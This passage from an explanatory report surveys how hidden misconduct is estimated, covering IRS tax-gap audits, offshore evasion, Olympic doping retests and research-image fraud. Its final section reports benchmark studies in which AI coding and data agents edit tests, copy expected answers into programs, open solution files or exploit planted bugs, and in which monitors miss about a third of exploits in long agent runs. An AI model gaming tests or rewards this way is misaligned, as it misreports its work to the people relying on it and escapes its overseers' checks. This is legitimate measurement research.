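Other errors push the estimates up. The analysts assume that every correction an examiner recommends is right, although taxpayers sometimes win on appeal. Non-response also affects random audits, as it does surveys. If someone who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, doesn't respond to repeated audit notices, the examiner typically disallows the whole credit, and the tax gap estimate treats all of it as misreported. For a different official statistic on the same credit, the IRS assumes that people who don't respond are as honest as similar people who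 do. The credit accounts for $28 billion of the $278 billion.

GAO's main complaint was that the IRS had never investigated why its examiners miss so much, or how much of the estimated amount reflects flaws in the method, detection controlled estimation. Managers in the division whose examiners do the audits were unfamiliar with the method. IRS officials told GAO that they didn't know whether its estimates are too high or too low, and that they couldn't test it in the field because they can't audit the same taxpayer twice. They suggested checking whether the undetected amounts vary with examiners' experience or pay grade. This could show whether training would help, but not what the most experienced examiners overlook.

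The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, including one to analyze the causes of undetected misreporting. GAO reports that by July 2025 the IRS was working with an outside group on a new way to estimate this misreporting, and planned to use the result in a publication due in summer 2026. The IRS also accepted five of TIGTA's six recommendations in full. For the other, TIGTA asked for a single set of written procedures for producing the estimates, and the IRS offered to put its existing documents and computer code in one project folder.

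The random audit sample fell from about 14,200 returns for 2015 to 3,400 for 2016, when the IRS examined only returns claiming certain credits. Officials expect about 4,000 a year from now on. All else equal, a sample of 4,000 makes margins of error nearly twice as wide as a sample of 14,000. The smaller sample is a particular problem for detection controlled estimation, because fewer examiners will reach 15 audits with the same kind of income. Officials may have to fill the gaps with older random audits or with ordinary audits, and using ordinary audits would bring back the selection problem.

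The new samples are also less random. For 2021 the IRS drew 1,500 returns by a method that gave every return a chance of selection. It chose another 2,500 using AI models that predicted which audits would lead to large changes in tax. Those 2,500 may reveal more about evasion by people with high incomes, but they don't represent the population as a whole. GAO adds that the IRS publishes no standard errors for the tax gap, so readers can't see how much precision the estimate has lost.

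### The figure for 2022 and the missing update

In its latest official figures, the IRS (2024) projected a gross tax gap of $696 billion for tax year 2022, or 15% of the tax due. Of this, $539 billion came from underreporting, $94 billion from people who reported their tax correctly but paid it late or not at all, and $63 billion from failure to file on time. The IRS expected to collect $90 billion eventually, which would leave a net gap of $606 billion.

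The 2022 figure is $200 billion higher than the average for 2014–2016. In its announcement, the IRS attributed the increase to economic growth and changes in sources of income, not to a change in taxpayers' behavior. But the method used for underreporting could not have shown a change in the rate of misreporting. No audits for 2022 were available, so analysts applied the earlier rates to the amounts on 2022 returns. Even a large change in how honestly Americans reported their income would have affected this part of the figure only through the amounts they reported.

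The projection also depends on how the IRS treats negative income, such as business losses. The IRS assumed that misreporting grows in line with the total of reported profits and losses, counting losses as positive amounts. Subtracting losses from profits instead would have lowered the 2022 projection by $39 billion.

An update covering 2023 was due in fall 2025 and has not appeared. Johnson, the former chief data officer of the IRS, writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned whether the estimates are useful and is reviewing how much of the gap is "addressable". Johnson argues that a review is reasonable but shouldn't delay publication, because without a baseline nobody can tell how recent staffing changes and tax laws have affected compliance. The update was still missing in September,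 when Bell (2026) wrote *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*. On 17 November 2026, EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* still gave the 2022 number as the most recent.

### An estimate of deliberate fraud

The IRS lacks the data to separate fraud from the rest of the tax gap. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (September 2026) estimates that the federal government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion a year to tax fraud, based on data from 2018 to 2024. GAO puts this at about 2–6% of the tax due in 2022, although dividing by the IRS's total of $4.6 trillion gives 2.5–6.6%.

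GAO produced the estimate by running a Monte Carlo simulation for each of three areas of evidence and combining the results. The first area is IRS records of proven and suspected fraud. The second is the part of the tax gap, detected and undetected, that may be fraudulent. The third is evasion in the shadow economy, meaning legal business that people deliberately hide from the government.

In such a simulation, analysts give each uncertain input a range instead of a single value, and a computer repeatedly picks random values from those ranges and calculates the outcome. Concord Coalition's *New GAO Report Provides First-Ever Estimate of Government-Wide Fraud* describes this procedure for an earlier GAO study of government-wide fraud. As an invented example, suppose that underreported tax is between $400 billion and $600 billion, that between 20% and 50% of it is deliberate, and that every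 value in each range is equally likely. Multiplying random picks from the two ranges gives a figure for deliberate underreporting between about $96 billion and $270 billion 95% of the time.

Most of that spread comes from the guess about how much is deliberate. Narrowing the guess to 20–30% would lower the top of the range below $180 billion, even with no new audits. A simulation like this is only as reliable as the evidence behind the analysts' assumptions. One of GAO's three inputs includes undetected fraud in the tax gap, so mistakes about what auditors miss could also affect the fraud estimate.

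GAO's wide range shows more of the uncertainty than the IRS's single figures do. It is also far above what one would infer from enforcement records. In fiscal year 2024 the IRS issued 1,400 fraud penalties worth $115 million and opened more than 2,600 criminal investigations, according to GAO's *Tax Fraud Costs Up to $304 Billion Each Year*. The penalties come to about a thousandth of the lowest estimate of the annual loss, though a penalty is not the same as the tax evaded.

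## Rechecks of the same people and papers with better evidence

The IRS corrects its random audits by comparing examiners with one another, but this can't measure income that no examiner can find. A recheck can uncover some of it, because investigators examine the same cases again with stronger methods and count what the first examination missed.

Suppose a first examination flags 10 of 1,000 cases and a later one finds another 40. If neither produces false positives and the second misses nothing, the first had a sensitivity of 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. If the second also misses some cases, the true sensitivity is lower. It may be lower still if investigators rechecked only the cases they distrusted, because the rest may include more violations. Real rechecks usually have at least one of these problems, so most give only a minimum for how many violations the first examination missed.

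### Offshore accounts and pass-through businesses

In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) rechecked the American random audits for 2006–2013. They count honest mistakes as evasion, as economists often do. The audits had found that 4.0% of all true income went unreported, but only 0.6% of the income of the top 0.01% of earners. Taken at face value, this would mean that the richest Americans evaded tax on a much smaller share of their income than Americans overall.

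Ordinary audits gave the first reason for doubt. In an average year, they covered 17% of the top 0.01% and led auditors to recommend $967 million in extra tax. That amount alone was 1.2% of the tax owed by the whole group, without counting any underpayment by people who weren't audited. The random audits, which should represent everyone in the group, implied that less than 0.05% of the tax owed was underpaid. Sampling error might explain the gap if the ordinary audits had caught every evader, but not if they had uncovered only half of the evasion.

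Better evidence came from a crackdown on secret foreign accounts that began in 2008. Banks handed over records, and the IRS let people confess and pay penalties without prosecution. Guyton and colleagues matched 50,020 people who used this disclosure program to their tax returns. Before confessing, 98 of them had been randomly audited by examiners who checked whether they had reported their foreign accounts. The examiners flagged fewer than five, a sensitivity of at most about 4%.

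That figure is probably somewhat too low, because people whom auditors had already caught had nothing left to disclose and would be missing from the list. But the full audit sample supports the same conclusion. Nearly 7% of the top 0.01% appeared on the researchers' lists of likely offshore evaders, while random audits had found undeclared accounts in a far smaller share of that group.

The other large gap involved pass-through businesses, which include partnerships and S corporations. These businesses pay no corporate income tax, and their owners report their shares of the profit on their own returns. In random audits of owners, examiners rarely audited the business itself, so they were likely to miss profit that was understated in the company's books. They found only 4.6% of pass-through income unreported, compared with 36.7% for sole proprietors, whose accounts they did inspect. When the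 IRS audited a random sample of 4,515 S corporation returns for 2003 and 2004, it found that the companies had left out 19.5% of their net income.

Even those audits may have missed a lot. Among large S corporations whose owners were in the top 0.1%, examiners found about 5% of income unreported, compared with roughly 15% for large companies with less wealthy owners. Yet high-income owners of large S corporations were the most likely to disclose using "micro-captive" insurance. In this scheme, a business pays deductible premiums to an offshore insurer that its owner controls. An internal IRS review judged most of the disclosed arrangements abusive.

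### How large the correction is

No one has thoroughly examined a random sample of rich taxpayers together with their businesses and foreign accounts, so Guyton and colleagues had to fill the gaps with assumptions. For offshore income, their main estimate starts from $1,058 billion of American wealth in tax havens in 2007. They assume that owners hid 95% of it and that it earned a taxable 6%, which gives

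$1,058 billion × 0.95 × 0.06 = $60 billion

of unreported income. Their low and high assumptions give $29 billion and $165 billion. Later data from foreign banks broadly support the assumed wealth and return. For pass-through businesses, the main estimate assumes that owners at every income level leave out 20% of business profits, which adds about $130 billion.

The table shows the effect on the top 1%. The last column also includes the IRS's own correction from detection controlled estimation.

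| Estimate | Top 1%'s share of all unreported income | Share of the top 1%'s income that is unreported | The same, with the IRS correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits alone | 11.4% | 2.3% | 12.4% |
| With low offshore and pass-through assumptions | 20.7% | 5.6% | 14.1% |
| With main assumptions | 33.0% | 9.2% | 17.1% |
| With high assumptions | 44.2% | 14.9% | 21.8% |

The additions raise the national total by only 11–29% above the IRS method's estimate, but under the main assumptions, the rate for the top 1% is four times what auditors detected. A tax authority that left out the additions would underestimate the total somewhat and be badly misled about who evades.

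The range reflects disagreement about assumptions more than sampling error. The high estimate for pass-through profits, for instance, uses a rate of 26%, close to what auditors found in the last random audits of partnerships, in 1982. Even the low estimate is more than double the rate detected among the top 1%, and it assumes the S corporation audits missed nothing.

### Why people at high risk of audit conceal more

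In the standard economic model of tax evasion, people weigh the tax they would save against the chance of being caught and the penalty. Guyton and colleagues also let people pay a fixed cost for better concealment, such as a shell company that holds a foreign account.

A simplified version shows how the choice works. Let a be the chance of an audit, s the chance that the auditor finds the hidden income, and s′ the lower chance after the taxpayer pays for concealment. If tax and penalties would come to P, concealment is worth its cost C when

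a(s − s′)P > C.

Suppose that the chance of an audit is 10% and that concealment cuts the chance that an audit discovers the evasion from 50% to 5%. A shopkeeper who would owe $4,000 if caught saves an average of $180 through concealment, too little to justify a shell company costing $20,000. An investor who would owe $4 million saves an average of $180,000, which is more than the company costs.

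Rich people would therefore buy more concealment even if everyone faced the same risk of audit, as long as the amount they want to hide grows with their income. In practice the IRS audits them more often, which raises a and makes concealment even more valuable. More audits of the same kind could push evasion into forms that those audits don't detect. If auditors could trace the shell company, s′ would be close to s and the incentive would disappear.

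The evidence fits this model but doesn't prove it. Participation in offshore accounts and abusive schemes rises steeply with income, even within the top 1%. But rich people also own more businesses and foreign assets for ordinary reasons, and these holdings give them opportunities for evasion that wage earners lack. Some apparent concealment may also be legal. Taxpayers in the top 0.01% dispute more than half of the extra tax that auditors recommend, while those in the bottom 90% dispute 10–20%.

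### The dispute with Auten and Splinter

In 2021, the economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter criticized how an early version of this work divided undetected income, other than offshore and pass-through income, between rich and poor. According to *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* (Reck, Risch and Zucman, 2021), they didn't challenge the finding that random audits miss those two kinds of income.

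The early version applied the IRS's four fixed multipliers for 2001 to the unreported income that auditors found on each return. Auten and Splinter pointed out that an auditor who found a lot on a return was probably thorough, so that return needs a smaller multiplier. Reck and colleagues replied that the opposite error also occurs, and gave an example in which 10% of auditors find all the unreported income and the other 90% find a fifth of it. Together they find 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%, so the right multiplier for the total is about 3.6.

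If many taxpayers each hide $100,000, the estimate is about $357,000 for the one in ten who gets a thorough auditor and about $71,000 for the other nine. The average is correct, but almost every individual figure is wrong. Some people appear much richer than they are and others somewhat poorer, and the net effect on the top 1% depends on how many people are near its boundary.

Auten and Splinter proposed multipliers that fall from 8, where auditors found very little, to 1, where they found the most. When Reck and colleagues applied these to the real audits, estimated evasion fell in the top 1% and rose in the bottom 95%. Reck and colleagues conceded that their own method might overstate evasion at the very top, but objected that the new multipliers did not come from data. Instead of applying multipliers to individual returns, the 2025 paper assigns shares of the undetected income directly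 to each income group. It does this under three sets of assumptions, and the choice among them moves the estimated rate for the top 0.1% by about ten percentage points. By comparison, adding offshore and pass-through income under the main assumptions raises the estimated rate for the top 1% as a whole by 4.7 points.

The argument is part of a larger argument about American inequality. Auten and Splinter assume that the top 1% have received a constant share of unreported income, about 18%, while Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman assume that the share rose as reported business income became more concentrated. The Tax Policy Center's *Measuring Income Inequality* reports that relying on audit results accounts for 2 percentage points of the 6-point gap between the two teams' estimates of the top 1%'s income share in 2014.

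Auten and Splinter attribute 18% of unreported income to the top 1%. Splinter defends the allocation in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter responds to Saez and Zucman* (2020) by noting that it agrees with special audit studies, but that agreement is weak evidence about income that auditors miss. Guyton and colleagues include offshore and pass-through income and put the top 1%'s share at 22–39%.

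Auten and Splinter have a stronger case on inequality itself. In a reply in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), they write that alternative assumptions change the income share of the top 1% very little. Guyton and colleagues' own estimates of that share for 2006–2013 range only from 20.3% to 22.4% once they include every kind of undetected income. Unreported income is a small part of all income, so even a large error in assigning it has a modest effect.

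### Retests of Olympic samples

Anti-doping bodies freeze urine and blood samples, so they can retest them years later. The International Olympic Committee could retest samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games for eight years, and the limit is ten years for samples from 2015 onward. Each sample contains little urine, so officials prefer to wait until laboratories have a new test. For the 2008 and 2012 samples, the new test was mainly one for long-term metabolites, which are breakdown products that stay in the body well after an athlete stops taking certain steroids.

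The figures for Beijing come from the IOC (2017), and those for London from the International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022). The counts of positives at the time come from Wassong (2026), in *Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees*.

| Games | Tests at the time | Positives at the time | Samples retested | Violations found by retests |
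|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 4,800 | 6 | 1,053 | 65 |
| London 2012 | 5,000 | 7 | 2,727 | 73 |

The original tests therefore caught roughly one in ten of the violations now known. Wassong counts 54 retest positives for Beijing instead of 65, which hardly changes that share. For Rio 2016, testers found six positives at the time, and retests had added ten more by May 2026, when Wassong's article appeared.

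Officials targeted certain samples rather than choosing them at random. For London, they considered the risk of doping in each sport and country, the findings of investigations and the condition of the sample. For Beijing, the second round focused mainly on medallists, according to the committee's statement in Dopinglist's *Second wave of reanalysis reveals banned substances in 45 athletes*. This targeting affected the results. Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* (2018) reports 23 positives among the first 265 London samples, or 8.7%, while the rate of violations across all 2,727 was 2.7%.

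Officials did not retest about 2,300 London samples. If 2% of these had revealed violations, as did 2% of the samples retested after the first 265, they would have added about 45. They probably came from lower-risk athletes, so they would have added fewer. Many more violations could be missing because the new tests still couldn't detect some drugs.

The violations that the retests found were very similar. Weightlifting and athletics accounted for 64 of the 73 in London, while cycling and swimming had one each. *Doping practices in international weightlifting* (Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues, 2021) examined the 61 weightlifters from the two Games whom retests caught, about 12% of the 515 who competed. Two steroids, stanozolol and dehydrochloromethyltestosterone, made up 83% of the substances detected, and all but three of the 61 had taken at least one of them.

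For weightlifters who used those steroids, the retests were a strong check on the original tests. They are much less informative about cyclists, who may have favored EPO or blood transfusions, so it would be a mistake to multiply the positives in every sport by ten.

The retests also can't show whether medallists dope more than other athletes. Of the 61 weightlifters, 34 had won medals, but officials had deliberately focused on medallists. The retests do show how much the official results depended on weak tests. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* cites a count of 134 violations that affected medals at the Summer Games between 1968 and 2012, of which retests uncovered 57%.

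### Blood markers at two world championships

Researchers can use blood samples to estimate the prevalence of doping without detecting a drug. EPO and transfusions change the number and age of red blood cells, and some of these changes last for weeks. In 2011 and 2013 the international athletics federation took blood from every athlete at its World Championships, so these samples don't have the selection bias of the Olympic retests. Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020) analyzed 3,683 samples in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*.

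They combined seven blood measurements into a single score and simulated how it would be distributed among undoped athletes and among athletes taking small doses of EPO. Let F₀(x) be the share of undoped athletes with a score below x, F₁(x) the share of doped athletes, and F(x) the share actually observed. If a fraction π had doped, then

F(x) = (1 − π)F₀(x) + πF₁(x),

and so

π = (F₀(x) − F(x))/(F₀(x) − F₁(x)).

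This is the Rogan–Gladen formula again, with the score as the test and x as the cutoff for a positive result. Faiss and colleagues added up the differences at every cutoff rather than choosing one, which amounts to dividing one area on a graph by another. The result is a prevalence for the group and doesn't identify any individual as a doper.

They estimated that 18% of endurance athletes had blood-doped in 2011 (95% interval 14–22%) and 15% in 2013 (12–19%), but chance could explain the difference. The 2011 survey's estimate of 43.6% covered every kind of doping and every event, so it and the 18% estimate could both be roughly right or both be wrong.

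The blood estimate depends on the simulated dose. In an invented example, the simulated dose of EPO raises the average score by one point, and the athletes' average is 0.18 points above that of undoped athletes, so the estimate is 18%. If the athletes used smaller doses that raised the score by half a point, the estimate from the same blood samples would be 36%.

Living at high altitude also naturally raises the number of red blood cells. Nobody recorded where athletes had trained before the 2011 championships, so the researchers assumed that half of the endurance athletes had spent time above 1,000 meters. The federation also announced the blood tests in advance, which gave dopers a chance to adjust.

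Results for individual countries varied widely. One country's estimate fell from 74% in 2011 to 9% in 2013, and another's fell from 89% to 25%. Each estimate is based on 16 to 31 athletes, and the interval for the second country in 2011 extends to 114%, which is impossible. Still, both declines were statistically significant, and they suggest that a single worldwide rate hides large differences between teams.

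### Patient data and duplicated images

In research, better evidence often means the raw data behind a paper. John Carlisle, an anesthetist and editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 clinical trials submitted to the journal between 2017 and 2020 and reported the results in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021). For 153 trials, the authors supplied a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. For the other 373, Carlisle had only averages and other summaries from the manuscript.

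| Carlisle's judgment | With patient data | Without patient data |
|---|---|---|
| Some false data | 67 of 153 (44%) | 6 of 373 (2%) |
| So flawed that the trial was worthless | 40 of 153 (26%) | 3 of 373 (1%) |

A spreadsheet can reveal blocks of copied rows or impossible patterns that disappear in an average. But the 153 trials with spreadsheets and the 373 without are different trials, and the journal didn't request spreadsheets at random. At first editors requested them when a trial worried them, and later they did so routinely for trials from certain countries. If Carlisle found all the false data in the 373 trials, 14% of all submitted trials contained false data. If false data was as common in the 373 as in the 153, the rate was 44%. The corresponding range for worthless trials is 8–26%.

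None of these figures is a rate of misconduct. Carlisle's "false data" could include miscalculations, and incompetence can ruin a trial as thoroughly as fraud. Of the 67 trials with false data in their spreadsheets, 40 were too flawed to salvage, so fraud severe enough to ruin a trial could account for at most about 60% of the 67, and the true share may be much lower. The assessments also rest on one person's judgment.

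For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), Elisabeth Bik visually screened 20,621 published papers from 40 journals for images that appeared more than once but supposedly showed different experiments. Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang confirmed her findings. All the papers had passed peer review, but 3.8% contained a problematic duplication.

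Sometimes an author had apparently inserted the same file twice. In other cases someone had rotated, shifted or retouched the copy, which is harder to do by accident. The researchers judged that at least half of the flagged papers, or about 2% of all papers screened, had features suggesting deliberate manipulation.

In a later study, *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication*, Bik, Fang and colleagues (2018) found duplications in 59 of 960 papers in the journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology*. After its editors asked the authors to explain, the journal corrected 41 papers, retracted five and took no action on 13. The researchers concluded that most of the duplications were errors made while preparing figures. The five retractions are 8% of the flagged papers, well below the half that looked deliberate in the first study. Neither share measures misconduct, since appearance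 doesn't prove intent and an editor may accept a dishonest explanation. Five retractions in 960 papers is still about 0.5%, several times the usual retraction rate.

Image screening is best at catching carelessness, such as a picture accidentally pasted twice, because nobody has tried to hide the duplication. A researcher who photographs an unrelated sample and labels it falsely leaves no duplicate to find.

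### Why a multiplier from caught cases fails

Estimating true prevalence with a multiplier requires assuming that the missed cases resemble the caught ones and were missed by chance. This is reasonable when an inspector overlooks some of many similar mistakes, but the assumption fails when people choose how to hide based on what the inspector can see.

Suppose 100 taxpayers hide cash sales and another 50 hide income offshore. Auditors catch half of the first group and none of the second. A recheck of the cash businesses correctly gives a multiplier of two, so the authority estimates that 100 people evade tax, when the true number is 150.

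Then the auditors improve and can catch 80% of the people who hide cash, so 40 of the 100 move their money offshore. Auditors now catch 48 of the remaining 60, and a new recheck gives a multiplier of 1.25. The estimate falls from 100 evaders to 60, although all 150 are still evading tax. The authority would see a higher detection rate and a lower estimate of evasion, and both would look like progress.

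Something similar seems to have happened in sport. Faiss and colleagues write that many dopers returned to blood transfusions once laboratories could detect EPO, and that no valid test can directly detect a transfusion of the athlete's own blood. Scaling up the number of positive EPO tests to correct for missed cases would still leave out those athletes, even if researchers had measured the test's sensitivity accurately.

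The error can also be an overestimate. The Olympic retests imply a multiplier of about ten because the old tests were poor at detecting two popular steroids. Applying the same multiplier to a drug that laboratories already detected well would overstate how many athletes used it.

Guyton and colleagues separately estimate the income concealed offshore and in pass-through businesses, then add both to what auditors find, rather than applying a single multiplier. They need evidence about each method of concealment, such as bank records or audits of the businesses, and must avoid counting the same income twice. The total still omits income hidden by methods that no one has yet exposed.

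## Measured rates of reward exploitation by AI systems

Unlike tax authorities and drug testers, AI developers can keep a complete record of what a system did and can design the task themselves, including any flaw in its scoring. Most published rates of reward exploitation come from tasks that researchers built to contain such a flaw. The rates range from zero to almost 100%, and differences between the tasks explain much of that range.

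### Programming problems with editable tests

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested AI agents on 154 hard problems from a public collection of programming contests. An agent is an AI model that uses tools and works through many steps on its own. For each problem, the agent had ten minutes and a folder containing the problem, a solution file to fill in, most of the test cases and the script that ran them. It could edit every file, so instead of solving the problem it could copy the expected answers into its program or change the tests.

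Nine of the problems had defective tests, which rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. Gabor and colleagues call these problems ambiguous. Some were almost impossible to pass honestly. The table shows results for three commercial coding agents with models from 2025. Each agent tried each problem once.

| Behavior | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
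|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation on 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Exploitation on 9 ambiguous problems | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| Partial shortcuts on clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

A partial shortcut is a program that fits the test cases without solving the problem in general, for example by returning 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues classify partial shortcuts as misaligned but not as reward exploitation. Counting them as exploitation would raise Claude's rate on clear problems from 2.1% to 22.8%. The table's percentages also come from small counts, with 0.7% representing one run and 44% representing four.

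One of the researchers' three ways of looking for exploits was to hold back up to ten test cases per problem and flag any program that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Of the fourteen programs flagged, seven were exploits, three were partial shortcuts and four were legitimate attempts that ran too slowly or mishandled an unusual case. This method also missed exploits. Claude copied answers into its program on three clear problems, but at least two of those programs failed the visible tests, so they were not flagged.

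A second check flagged any change to the test files. Most of the changes it found were Gemini deleting the test script after passing honestly, which the researchers did not count as exploitation. Finally, AI judges read each problem and the finished program. Judging 308 programs from Codex and Claude, GPT-5 missed two of 12 exploits (the paper's other counts imply 11) and wrongly flagged three programs. Its sensitivity was 83% and its false-positive rate 1%, but with only 12 exploits, the true sensitivity could be from about 55% to 95%.

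Even that range may be too favorable. People reviewed the programs that some detector had flagged, spot-checked a few others and assumed the rest had no exploits. A program whose exploit every detector missed would therefore be counted as exploit-free unless a spot check caught it. The IRS has the same problem when it measures its examiners against the best of them.

### Shortcuts planted in data

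In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted the flaw in the data instead of the tests. Their agents wrote programs that made predictions from tables of numbers, and tried to improve their score on a public test set. In one task, rows from the same source, such as the same user, appeared in both the training data and the public test set, so an agent could look up a source's average instead of predicting. In another, the test rows were near-copies of training rows. In the third, the labels were as random as coin flips, so no program could reliably beat 50% without a shortcut. A hidden test set without the shortcuts showed whether an improvement was genuine.

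Seven agents did 180 runs each, covering the three tasks, three dataset sizes and two sets of instructions, with ten repeats of each combination. Two AI judges read the record of each run, the final program and both scores, then decided whether the program exploited the benchmark. On average, they judged that it did in 57.1% of 1,258 runs. The rate for individual agents ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. In its remaining runs, the rate was 46.8%.

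The overall figure is the average of 82.5% for shared sources, 72.5% for near-copies and 16.3% for coin flips. Without the coin-flip task, it would be 77.5%. Prasad and colleagues first had agents work on a more open-ended project, improving the training of a language model, and saw no clear cheating even when they put the agents under pressure. They chose smaller tasks partly because agents on open-ended ones can always find more honest adjustments to make, so cheating is harder to provoke.

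Their definition of exploitation is also broad. The judges' instructions covered any submission that did well on the public test and badly on the hidden one for the planted reason, even if the agent got there by ordinary optimization. In half of the runs, the agent's instructions asked for the best score and put the test answers off limits but didn't mention shared sources. A human data analyst might use a source's average in good faith under those rules. The instructions in the other half explicitly ruled out such shortcuts, so those runs are better evidence. Their exploitation rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% in the runs without the explicit ban. Most of the difference came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%.

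The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third judge from an unrelated model family put the overall rate at 59.5%. The agreement shows that the two judges applied the definition consistently, but they could still make the same mistakes. When Prasad and colleagues compared them with human reviewers, each matched the human verdict in 19 of 25 cases. Most of these cases were chosen for their difficulty, so 76% is probably lower than the judges' overall accuracy. It also doesn't give their sensitivity or false-positive rate.

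### Environments that record exploits automatically

A task can also be built to record exploits without a judge. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) placed text games such as Wordle inside a simulated file system and planted exploits in it. Software between the model and the game logs every action, including any use of a planted exploit. The table gives the results for 12 models.

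| Planted exploit | What the software counts | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| File containing the solution | Opening it | 12.7% | 0–56% |
| Bug in the game's code | Using the bug | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| File containing the opponent's instructions | Opening it | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| File that feeds text to the opponent | Writing in it | 3.8% | 0–31% |

The software counts a sequence of three games if the model uses an exploit in any of them. The average across all four exploits is 17.2% of sequences. The share of games would also be 17.2% if every counted sequence had an exploit in all three games, but 5.7% if each had an exploit in only one.

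For these actions, sensitivity is practically 100% and the false-positive rate is practically zero, but the software doesn't record why the model acted. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity, or that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. In Wordle, for instance, the instructions didn't forbid reading other files. The method also misses any exploits that the designers didn't plant.

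The designers' choices strongly affect the rate. In separate experiments with five models, exploitation generally rose as the games became harder and fell when the exploit was harder to find. Instructions forbidding exploitation also reduced it, but not to zero. A model's rate on one exploit is also a poor guide to its rate on another. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but used the bug in 28% of sequences, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used the bug in 8% and read the opponent's instructions in 34%. The bug figures come from about 25 sequences per model, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

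Another way to avoid judges is to set a task that no one can pass honestly. ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks, has tests that contradict the instructions, so any program that passes has exploited them. This method misses failed attempts to exploit the tests. Gabor and colleagues point out that in some apparent exploits the model corrects a wrong test, which a user might welcome even though the instructions forbid it. They cite exploitation rates of about 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4 on one version of ImpossibleBench, far below the 44% and 33% on their own ambiguous problems. They suggest that models may be more willing to copy in an answer that is also correct than one that is plainly wrong.

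### How accurate monitors are

Ordinary work contains no planted exploits, so measuring exploitation there usually requires a monitor. *RH-Detect*, by Quan and colleagues, combines eleven public datasets of AI behavior into one benchmark. The researchers tested monitors on 5,021 transcripts from six of those datasets, and about half of the transcripts contain an exploit. Each monitor estimated the probability of an exploit, and the researchers counted an estimate of 50% or more as a flag.

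Quan and colleagues publish false-positive rates, overall accuracy and the differences in sensitivity between groups of datasets. The sensitivities below follow from those figures and the number of exploits in each dataset. The last column covers MALT and TRACE, the two datasets of long runs in which agents use tools.

| Monitor | False-positive rate | Sensitivity, all six datasets | Sensitivity, four other datasets | Sensitivity, MALT and TRACE |
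|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2.2% | 89% | 94% | 66% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3.5% | 90% | 94% | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.4% | 86% | 91% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2% | 79% | 84% | 55% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 35.3% | 85% | 88% | 73% |

On the two datasets most like an agent's real work, the monitors with the lowest false-positive rates missed about a third of exploits. GPT-5 Nano, the least accurate monitor overall, was slightly more accurate than the others on these two datasets. It caught the most exploits there, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the honest runs. Most of its false alarms came from the other four datasets.

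Accuracy also varies with the type of exploit. The four stronger monitors correctly classified at least 98% of transcripts about tampering with the code that calculates the reward, 91–95% of those about padding an answer to please the scorer, and only 54–72% of those about interfering with the surrounding system, such as by changing a time limit, though this last category has at most 43 examples. GPT-5 Nano was more accurate on interference (79%) than on reward tampering (58%).

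Detection also depends on how transcripts are prepared. When Quan and colleagues removed the written reasoning from them, Qwen 3.5 Flash became somewhat worse at telling exploits from honest work, while a smaller Qwen model became better.

Real exploits may be harder to catch than these. About 85% of the transcripts come from datasets whose creators had prompted a model to produce exploits, and an exploit made on request is probably easier to recognize. Less than a fifth of the transcripts come from datasets whose labels had been checked by people. But all of these monitors are inexpensive models, and developers can use stronger ones.

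False positives matter more when exploits are rare. Gabor and colleagues cite a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found that GPT-5 exploited its reward in 18 of 789 attempts at software and research tasks, or 2.3%. They give METR's monitoring error rates as 4.6% for false positives and 16.7% for missed exploits. Over 789 attempts, these rates would produce about 35 false flags and 15 correct ones, so someone who counted flags without checking them would report a rate of 6.4%.

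### From tempting tasks to ordinary work

A benchmark measures how often a system exploits a flaw when one is present, but the rate in ordinary work also depends on how often such flaws occur. In *EvilGenie*, Codex exploited 44% of the ambiguous problems and 0.7% of the clear ones. Those rates would imply exploitation in 1.1% of an employer's tasks if 1% of them had defective tests, and in about 14% if 30% did, even though the agent would be equally inclined to exploit in both cases.

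The result from Prasad and colleagues does not establish a lower bound on how often agents pursue inflated scores when they have the opportunity, as they describe it, because other opportunities may be less tempting or harder to notice. The ordinary rate could also be higher than the rate measured on a benchmark. METR's 2.3% for GPT-5 is about three times the rate that Gabor and colleagues found on clear problems, perhaps because METR's tasks are more complex.

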